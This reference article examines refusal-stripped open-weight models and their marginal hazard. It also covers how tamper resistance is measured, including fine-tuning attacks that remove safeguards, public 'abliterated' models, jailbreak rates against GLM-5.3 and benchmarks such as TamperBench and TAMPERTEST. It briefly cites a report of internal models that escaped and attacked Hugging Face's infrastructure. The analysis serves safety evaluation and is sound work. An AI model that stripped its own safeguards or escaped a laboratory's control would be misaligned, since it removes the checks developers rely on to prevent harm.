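# Tamper-resistant safeguards and the marginal hazard of refusal-stripped models

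## Open weights, refusals and models with the refusals removed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which produce text or computer code in response to written requests. Developers usually train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Anyone who has the parameters can try to undo that training. Evaluators, who assess how dangerous a model could become, often undo it themselves before the model is released, which gives them a copy that answers requests the released version refuses.

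Many open-weight models are not open source. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the parameters. By that standard, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM are only open-weight. The difference matters little for safeguards, because the parameters alone are enough to run and modify a model.

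Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two groups on computer security tasks. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

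### Knowledge and willingness

These parameters are mostly weights, numbers that set how strongly each node of a neural network acts on the next and so determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The longest stage, pre-training, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The evidence suggests that a model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

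Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind, but it starts from working weights and usually needs far less data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. The same procedure can also serve harmful purposes, because it moves the weights toward whatever behaviour the new examples reward.

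Refusal training uses fine-tuning to make a model likely to respond to certain kinds of request with a refusal, which is ordinary output, a short text that declines the request. The training leaves the model's knowledge of the subject largely unchanged.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, on several sets of biology questions. The version meant for release scored 0.0 on one set, which calls for long written answers, because it refused. It seldom refused on the other sets, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and on most of them it scored close to other leading open-weight models. A reader who saw only the zero could wrongly conclude that the model lacked any knowledge of biology.

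The team then trained the model to stop refusing. Afterwards it refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, stayed about the same. A further version, which the team also trained to be better at biology, scored above the human expert baseline on the long-answer questions. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise from zero partly to the missing refusals and partly to added skill, so it overstates how much ability the refusals had hidden.

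A developer who wants a model to lack the knowledge itself has to keep the material out of the training data or try to remove it afterwards. Both approaches differ from teaching the model to refuse, and Casper and colleagues report that removing knowledge after training is hard.

### Safeguards outside the model

Refusal training is only one of the protections around a closed model. The weights are on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests, so every request passes through equipment the developer controls. The developer can screen requests and answers with separate filters, check who the customers are, look for patterns of abuse across many conversations, and close accounts. A user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusals, still has to get the request and the answer past the filters.

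None of this machinery is in the weights. A person who downloads a model runs it on their own or rented hardware and decides what other software runs with it. Developers can publish a filter with the weights, and some do, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The UK AI Security Institute (2025) agrees in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but says the tools still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and save honest businesses the work of building their own.

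Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. Researchers have shown that this can also weaken refusals, but the altered model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor and withdraw it.

Safeguards that run on a developer's servers don't come with downloaded weights, as the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that month that Z.ai was holding back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. The company described systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users. Of these layers, only the training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring work only when Z.ai, or someone who sets up similar systems, runs the model.

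Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, can build complete software exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic limited the model to trusted defenders so that they could find and repair flaws first. They contrast this with Z.ai's open release of GLM-5.3, a model they regard as lacking meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they acknowledge that the open model also benefits defenders. Whichever company judged better, only Anthropic could still narrow or end access to its model after the launch.

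### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with that of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies users had already downloaded.

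Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes model weights, so the point is accepted both by people who release weights and by people who worry about the practice.

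Hosting sites can still take a model down after its release, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated users will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can also publish a safer successor and hope it makes the old model obsolete, though nobody has to switch.

Altered copies of open-weight models are just as permanent as the originals. Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, others can download it without knowing how the removal works. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This makes what happens before release especially important, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses.

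### Developer, outsider, evaluator

The developer has the original weights and the training data, and cannot undo a decision to release the weights. There are good reasons to release them. Researchers can inspect an open model directly, a hospital or ministry can run it without sending data abroad, and groups that could never afford to train such a model can build on it. Bengio and colleagues accept that, for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

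Many people who download a model's weights lack the skill or the motive to remove its safeguards. Some weaken them by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues note. The concern is with the few who have a harmful aim. For the largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This reduces the risk, but less than it first appears, because once one capable person has altered the model, others need only the hardware to run it.

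Evaluators want to know the worst harm a release could cause. They may work for the developer, for a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or for an independent group such as SecureBio, a non-profit that ran biology tests on gpt-oss with OpenAI. They cannot judge this harm from the model as released. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe the released version, whereas a determined attacker would alter the model.

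OpenAI altered gpt-oss as an attacker might, measured what the altered model could do, and kept the altered weights private. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute recommends full access for auditors on the same grounds, because a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot assess what changes to the model would do.

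This puts the evaluator in an odd position. They have to get past safeguards that the developer hopes nobody can remove, because an evaluator who fails learns something about the safeguards but little about the model's abilities.

### Stripped, helpful-only and restored variants

Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) that weakens its safeguards. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines it as secret interference with a system during its development.

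A refusal-stripped variant is a copy of a model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. For example, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss not to refuse, and gave it no special training in biology or computer security. That version has essentially the same knowledge as the released model, but it answers requests that the released model would decline.

A helpful-only model also complies with every request, but it usually comes from the developer, who makes it before harmlessness training or without it, so there is no safeguard to defeat. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker might extract from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They also call their refusal-stripped gpt-oss "helpful-only", and the two kinds of model may well be indistinguishable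 in conversation. However, outsiders can try to strip the refusals from gpt-oss because its weights are public, whereas only OpenAI can make a helpful-only o3.

Developers sometimes supply similar models to customers. Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, available only to vetted organisations. It is not fully helpful-only, since the description covers only cybersecurity safeguards.

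A restored variant is a copy to which someone has added back knowledge that the developer kept out or removed. The nearest published case is again gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered the model's pre-training data for hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues later trained a copy intensively in biology. The example is imperfect because there may have been little to restore. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

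Even so, the case shows why a restored variant is harder to make than a stripped one. Stripping changes how a model responds to requests, using knowledge the model already has. To restore a model, its maker must supply the missing knowledge in a form fit for training, and Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would probably have.

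How much expected harm does a refusal-stripped variant add when the original model is already open to everyone? How does this added harm, called the variant's marginal hazard, change as the original model's safeguards become harder to remove?

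## What the marginal hazard of a stripped variant is

The marginal hazard of a refusal-stripped variant is the expected harm with the variant minus the expected harm in an otherwise identical world without it. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Nobody can observe both worlds, so anyone estimating marginal hazard has to work out what would-be misusers could have done without the variant.

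If an evaluator strips an open-weight model and the copy leaks, a criminal group that has already stripped the same model gains nothing, but a group that wanted a stripped model and lacked the skill to make one may gain a great deal. The marginal hazard of the evaluator's copy is the extra harm that groups of the second kind would do with it, weighted by the chance of a leak.

Any harm that a stripped variant prevents reduces its marginal hazard. If tests on the variant persuade a developer to keep a dangerous model closed, for example, the variant's marginal hazard could be negative. The calculations below leave out this benefit and count only the harm from leaks.

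The marginal hazard of a stripped variant is the harm it adds beyond what misusers could already do without it. Testing a variant shows what it can do, but two equally capable variants can differ greatly in the harm they add. An evaluator's stripped copy gives misusers little that they lack if anyone can easily strip the released model, but it would be much more valuable to them if hardly anyone can.

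Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate a related quantity before training begins: the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. The gap measures how much a person gains by stripping a model, but marginal hazard also depends on how many people can do so.

### A worked example

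The following example is invented. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers describe no real model.

Suppose a developer has released an open-weight model with some safeguard against tampering. If every would-be misuser had the model's full capability, together they would do 100 units of harm. A fraction F of them have the money, skill and data to turn the released model into a harmful one, and this group does 100F units of harm whatever the evaluator does. The evaluator holds a stripped variant, which leaks to everyone with probability p = 1%.

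If the variant stays secret, the harm is 100F. If it leaks, the harm is 100. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the total expected harm:

(1 − p) × 100F + p × 100 = 100F + p(1 − F) × 100

Without the variant, the expected harm would be 100F. Subtracting that leaves the marginal hazard:

p(1 − F) × 100

The factor (1 − F) stands for the misusers who could not have stripped the model themselves. The hazard share is the marginal hazard divided by the total expected harm from the model and the variant, so it measures the fraction of that harm that the variant adds.

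| Fraction F who can convert the model | Harm without the variant | Marginal hazard | Total expected harm | Hazard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.05 | 95.05 | about 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | about 1% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 | about 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 1 | about 1.1 | about 91% |

In the top row, the safeguard stops almost no misusers, and the evaluator's copy accounts for little of the hazard. In the bottom row, the safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 misusers, and the copy accounts for 91% of the remaining hazard. The copy's share rises mainly because the total hazard falls from about 95 units to about 1.1, so a high share does not mean that the safeguard has backfired.

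The marginal hazard rises from 0.05 to nearly 1, but it can never exceed p × 100, which here is 1 unit, because (1 − F) is never more than 1. For each unit of harm that a better safeguard prevents outsiders from causing, the variant's marginal hazard rises by only p units, here a hundredth of a unit. A stronger safeguard therefore lowers total harm as long as a leak is not certain.

The value of F affects where further effort prevents the most harm. With F at 0.95, halving the chance of a leak would prevent only about 0.025 units of harm. With F at 0.001, it would prevent about half a unit, whereas even a perfect safeguard would prevent only a tenth of a unit more.

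F should weight misusers by how much harm they would do. The example treats them all as equally harmful, but real misusers differ enormously in what they can do. Tse and colleagues sort them into ordinary users who rely on published tools, skilled developers with modest hardware, professional engineering teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the model developer's. If a handful of well-resourced actors would do most of the harm, a safeguard that stops nearly everyone else could still leave F high.

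### How it differs from the marginal risk of a release

Debates about open models use a similar term, marginal risk, for a different comparison. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk open models add to society relative to closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other reference point. By this measure, an open model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia, even if the answer looks alarming by itself.

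Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies alone could not show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

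Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two threats and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for nonconsensual sexual images of real people. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares that version, non-experts can use it far more easily than photo-editing software.

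The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That judgement no longer holds for the strongest open models. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues had assessed that GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, lists closed models and pre-existing technologies as the two baselines to compare against. An open model might add a lot of hazard compared with web search but very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues advise against assuming that closed release is intrinsically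 safer.

By January 2025, there was a broad consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The same report warns that a regulator could approve every new model because each adds only a little risk compared with what is already available, and still end up with an unacceptably dangerous technology. The proposed remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and compare the accumulated total with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the concern about small increases adding up.

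Few measurements of marginal hazard exist. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

Marginal risk and marginal hazard are both counterfactual, but they have different baselines. The baseline for marginal risk is a world in which the developer never released the model, whereas the baseline for marginal hazard includes the release and omits only the evaluator's variant. Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines, so marginal hazard can count as an application of their method with an unusual baseline, in which anyone can already download the original model.

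In the worked example, lowering F from 0.95 to 0.001 reduces the harm added by the release itself from 95 units to 0.1, but raises the marginal hazard of the variant from 0.05 to about 1. The harm figures for the release leave the variant aside and assume that misusers have no other model to turn to. Someone who took the 0.05 for the risk of the release would badly underestimate that risk.

The frog objection also applies to variants. If ten organisations each hold a stripped copy, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 9.6%. Each organisation could fairly call its own copy a small addition, but when F is 0.001, the ten copies together add about 9.6 units of expected harm.

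### When stripped copies are already public

Anyone can already download stripped versions of many open-weight models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 models with the "abliterated" label in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

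If a good stripped copy of a model is public, the evaluator's own stripped variant has almost no marginal hazard. Nearly everyone who would use the evaluator's variant if it leaked could use the public copy instead, so the outcome is close to the top row of the table, however hard the model was to strip.

For example, a leak from an evaluator who had stripped GLM-5.3 in autumn 2026 would have changed very little, because stripped versions were available elsewhere. In early October, Hugging Face took down one that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking, but in November Stokel-Walker found another by the same creator still on the site, available to users who accepted certain conditions. SC Media reported that a company has also launched a service that gives paying customers a stripped GLM-5.3 through a web browser or an API, so they need neither the skill to strip the model nor the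 hardware to run it.

However, the number of stripped models on a website is a poor guide to hazard. A thousand stripped copies of a weak model do not add up to one dangerous copy, and a label does not show how well the stripping worked. The creator of the GLM-5.3 version that stayed online reports that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* provides more useful evidence. It searched 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face for versions modified to get around safeguards, then tested a selection of them on unsafe prompts. Judging an evaluator's variant would require such tests on public copies of the same model.

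The first public copy of a stripped model adds far more harm than a second copy of equal quality, which adds next to nothing. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between this and offering stripped models to everybody. In the example, that gap is (1 − F) × 100 units of harm, or 95 units when F is 0.05. Deliberately publishing a stripped copy raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 100%, so the first public copy adds those 95 units.

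F is less stable than it looks, because the people who can do the conversion can also publish the result. Suppose F is 0.05 and there is a 90% chance that one of them will publish a copy. The evaluator's variant then adds harm only in the remaining 10% of cases, and its marginal hazard falls from 0.95 units to 0.095. This drop is bad news, since it occurs only because the safeguard will probably fail for everybody.

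### When someone steals a closed model

With a closed model, by contrast, outsiders do not have the weights, so they cannot convert the model by tampering, and F is close to zero apart from jailbreaks. A leaked stripped or helpful-only version would give misusers both the weights and a model without refusals, so its marginal hazard is near the ceiling of p × 100. The same is true of a stripped copy of an open-weight model in the weeks before release, while evaluators are testing the copy and nobody outside has the original.

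If someone then steals the closed model's ordinary weights and keeps them private, the baseline changes only for the group that holds them. A leak of the stripped variant would still be as harmful as before in anyone else's hands. If the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight in effect, and anyone with the resources to strip it can do so. F may then be high, since refusal training is often the only safeguard left. Publication therefore lowers the variant's marginal hazard but sharply raises total harm.

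A single break-in might also yield both the ordinary weights and the stripped variant. If the thief would have taken the ordinary weights anyway and could have stripped them, the variant saves only the work of stripping, so its marginal hazard is small even if the thief uses it for every attack. But if the evaluator keeps the variant somewhere less secure than the developer's own servers, the theft might be possible only because the variant exists. In that case, all the resulting harm counts toward the variant's marginal hazard.

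The 1% chance of a leak in the example is illustrative, not an estimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, describe how models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. That attack was not a theft of weights, but it is evidence against assuming that whatever a laboratory keeps inside will stay there.

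### When stripping damages the model

OpenAI's stripped version of gpt-oss scored about as well as the original on difficult science questions. But it is uncertain how well stripping works on the largest models, and their stripped copies often perform worse than the originals.

If the evaluator's copy is damaged, a leak does less harm, so the marginal hazard is smaller. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that harm is proportional to ability and that every stripped copy, whoever makes it, has 60% of the original's ability. Then every harm figure in the table is multiplied by 0.6, and the hazard shares stay the same.

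The marginal hazard is greater if the evaluator has a better copy than outsiders can make. A developer's helpful-only model, for instance, has not been damaged by stripping. Suppose outsiders' copies have 60% of the original ability and the developer's has all of it. A leak would then help even the people who had already stripped the model, because they could replace their damaged copy with an intact one. With F at 0.95, the expected harm is 57 units without the variant and 100 after a leak, so the marginal hazard is 1% of the difference, or 0.43 units. That is more than eight times the 0.05 in the table, although just as many people can strip the model.

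So the marginal hazard depends on both whether outsiders can remove the refusals and how good their stripped version is compared with the evaluator's copy. The ceiling of p × 100 still holds, provided that 100 units is the harm everyone would do with the best version in existence.

### When a rival model has no safeguard

If would-be misusers already have an equally capable model whose safeguards are easy to bypass, a strong safeguard on a new model prevents little, and a leak of the evaluator's stripped variant adds little. For example, a developer might release an open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3, with a safeguard that almost nobody can break. According to the table, the evaluator's stripped variant should then be close to its maximum marginal hazard, but misusers could use GLM-5.3 instead. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100%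 of the time with simple techniques.

The hazard share is uninformative when the new model and its variant together add almost nothing to what misusers can already do. It is then one tiny number divided by another, so small errors in either could give it almost any value.

A model's marginal hazard can be near zero even when the world is unsafe. If two developers release equally dangerous models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would change nothing. The harm would disappear only if both held back. Counterfactual differences can help decide whether one more copy matters, but they can miss a danger that several parties create together.

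A rival also has to be equal at the dangerous task in question, and a model can catch up at different times in different fields. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, compared Z.ai's earlier open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber. These gaps fit the lag of four to seven months reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

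The marginal hazard of a stripped frontier model is therefore temporary. A commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, concludes from the spread of such models that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should concentrate on securing their computer systems. If open models keep catching up and their safeguards keep failing, the marginal hazard of any particular variant will fall towards zero within months of the original model's launch.

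Those months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while access was limited to them. If a stripped copy of a model that strong had leaked in the first week, attackers could have used it to search for those flaws before defenders had found them. The same leak in late September would have added much less, because GLM-5.3 was public by then.

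## What tamper resistance is and how it is measured

The fraction F of misusers who can convert a released model depends on the conversion cost, which is the money, skill and data that conversion requires. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard while keeping the model useful. More resistance raises the conversion cost and lowers F.

No known safeguard is impossible to remove. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines resistance in terms of how much training an attacker can do. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and the highest score they will accept. A model has "strong resistance" if no amount of harmful fine-tuning pushes it past that score, and "weak resistance" if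 fine-tuning eventually does, but only after more training than the attacker can do. If Casper and colleagues are right, developers can achieve only weak resistance.

### A safe rated for fifteen minutes

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares claims about safeguards with the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover longer attacks or tools outside that set.

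A comparable claim about a model would state the attacker's methods, the data, the amount of training and the score that counts as a break-in. Qi and colleagues argue that a developer who claims durability without such limits has to test against every change an adversary might make to the weights. Besides fine-tuning, these changes include pruning, which deletes parts of the network, and merging, which combines one model with another. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have not yet seriously tested tamper-resistant methods against these other attacks.

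The comparison with safes overstates the models' protection in one respect. A safe that takes fifteen minutes to open is useful because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody interrupts a person who has downloaded a model's weights. If an attempt ruins the model, they can start again from the original file, and once the defender has finished, they can choose how long to train. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against treating resistance to a fixed amount of training as durable protection. It borrows a check from older research on attacks against machine learning, which is to lengthen the attack and see whether it does better. Researchers in that field had observed that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

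Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the recovery time for one specified attack as the first training step at which the model's average error on a set of harmful examples falls to a chosen threshold. For a family of attacks, it is the shortest recovery time among them. Adding an attack to the family can shorten this time but never lengthen it, so a test that covers only some of the attacks gives a figure that is either right or too high.

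### Hostile prompts, accidents and adversaries

Tampering changes the model and a jailbreak does not, so a safeguard can work well against one and badly against the other. For example, a model might refuse nearly every hostile prompt but comply after a little fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Hardening a model against fine-tuning could also make it easier to jailbreak, so *Immunization* calls for defenders to check that it has not.

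Qi and colleagues also distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who weaken a model's refusals by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns any adversary who sets out to remove them. A safeguard that makes most attacks harder can reduce accidents and casual misuse, but it doesn't improve worst-case security if the easiest attack stays as easy as before. The easiest attack matters a great deal for open-weight models, because whoever finds it can publish a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

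A good test can report both the worst case and the effort an attack might take. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tries nine kinds of tampering on each model and searches through 40 configurations of each kind. It reports the highest harmfulness that any attack reached, and the average across the malicious attacks as a sign of how much searching an attacker might have to do.

### Why the altered model has to stay capable

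Damaging a model badly enough will stop it from refusing, but it may then answer every harmful request with nonsense. A test that counts only refusals would record this as a successful attack and make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

Hossain and colleagues accept an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than 10%. When they removed this limit, the search found models that scored high on harmfulness but had lost so much ability that they might be of no practical help to a criminal.

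The 10% threshold is a convention, and relaxing it to 20% raised the measured harmfulness further, sharply for two small Qwen3 models. Hossain and colleagues concede that not every successful attack may need to preserve general ability. Someone who wants help breaking into networks, for example, loses little if the model gets worse at answering history questions. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

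The released model must also be useful before anyone attacks it, which *Immunization* calls stability. Otherwise, a developer could achieve perfect resistance by releasing a model that can do nothing. The paper also requires a safeguard to hold against harmful data the defender has never seen. Letting honest users fine-tune the model for harmless work is optional, but a safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would give those users a reason to break it.

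### Steps, tokens, operations and dollars

Many published results measure tamper resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. Steps are easy to count, but comparing them is difficult when batch sizes differ, because a step on 64 examples uses eight times as many as a step on 8. A deeper problem, shown by Rosati and colleagues, is that two copies of a model with identical outputs can need different numbers of steps, because the count depends partly on how the weights represent the model.

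A token count measures the amount of text in the attack. This is closer to what an attacker has to gather, which matters most when a safeguard works by keeping knowledge out of the model. But it counts a page of rare expert material the same as a page of ordinary web text, and it doesn't account for the size of the model.

The number of computing operations (individual additions and multiplications) does reflect model size, since in ordinary training it is roughly proportional to the tokens multiplied by the parameters. It doesn't measure the attacker's skill or the work of finding the data. Some researchers divide this number by the operations used in the original training. Using that ratio, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to regain medical knowledge, whether the developer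 had filtered the training data or used unlearning. The ratio shows how much less computation it takes to tamper with a model than to build one, but the burden on an attacker depends on the absolute number of operations.

Resistance can seem to rise or fall as models grow, depending on how it is measured. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and also trained models against some of those documents during pre-training. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model's prediction error on such papers down to that of an unprotected model. Here is the same attack on their smallest and largest models, measured in three ways.

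| Measure | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | about 5 times as many |
| Computing operations, relative to the smaller model | 1 | about 49 | about 49 times as many |
| Fine-tuning tokens as a share of pre-training tokens | about 0.017% | about 0.010% | about 40% lower |

Glarou and Jaggi report the token counts and the 0.010% figure. The other figures follow from the proportionality just described and from their practice of pre-training on about 20 tokens per parameter. All three rows are correct, but a reader who saw only the last would conclude that the safeguard weakens with size. Glarou and Jaggi stress that even the larger token count is small in absolute terms.

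Cost in dollars is the measure closest to what an attacker weighs up. Casper and colleagues observe that a safeguard may resist thousands of steps, yet the attack that defeats it may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The price of one successful run is still incomplete, since it omits failed runs, the attacker's own time and collecting the data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need to get the data would hinder an attacker.

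### Measuring the whole course of an attack

All of these measures give the effort needed to cross a single line. Two models can end an attack in the same state although one held out for 400 steps and the other for 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore test a model repeatedly while they fine-tune it. At each step t they define a tamper resistance score:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

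Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Capability is the average share it gets right on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under this score over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack rather than raw areas.

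In an invented example, two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, and the safety of each drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The first model's safety drops at step 400, so its TRI is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.37. The second model's safety drops at step 50, so its TRI is about 0.20. The two models would get the same score if they were tested only at the end of the attack.

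Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at each moment before averaging, so a model adds to its TRI only while it is both safe and capable. A model that is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half, averages 0.5 on each measure. Multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but the TRI is zero because either safety or capability is zero at every moment.

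The paper ranked eleven models using attacks of 500 steps, with tests every 100 steps. A version of Llama 3 protected by a method called TAR came last. Its safety averaged 0.917, which would have looked very good in a test of safety alone, but its capability averaged only 0.144, so the method had kept the model safe by badly damaging its capability. (The paper's table lists its TRI as 0.145, but the text gives 0.161.)

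The top of the ranking is harder to interpret. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first, with 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. The TRI combines a model's initial score with how well that score holds up, so a model whose score never changes gets full credit even if it has no safeguard to lose. Small differences between models also mean little. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1, but changing only the number of examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. Each test had only 100 questions, so sampling error alone is about five percentage points. The attacks lasted only 500 steps, so the TRI doesn't measure resistance to longer ones.

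### What proxy benchmarks blur

Researchers seldom test whether an altered model can help someone build a weapon. Instead, they use proxy benchmarks, which are harmless tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the knowledge to suppress because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability, and Glarou and Jaggi followed them in this choice.

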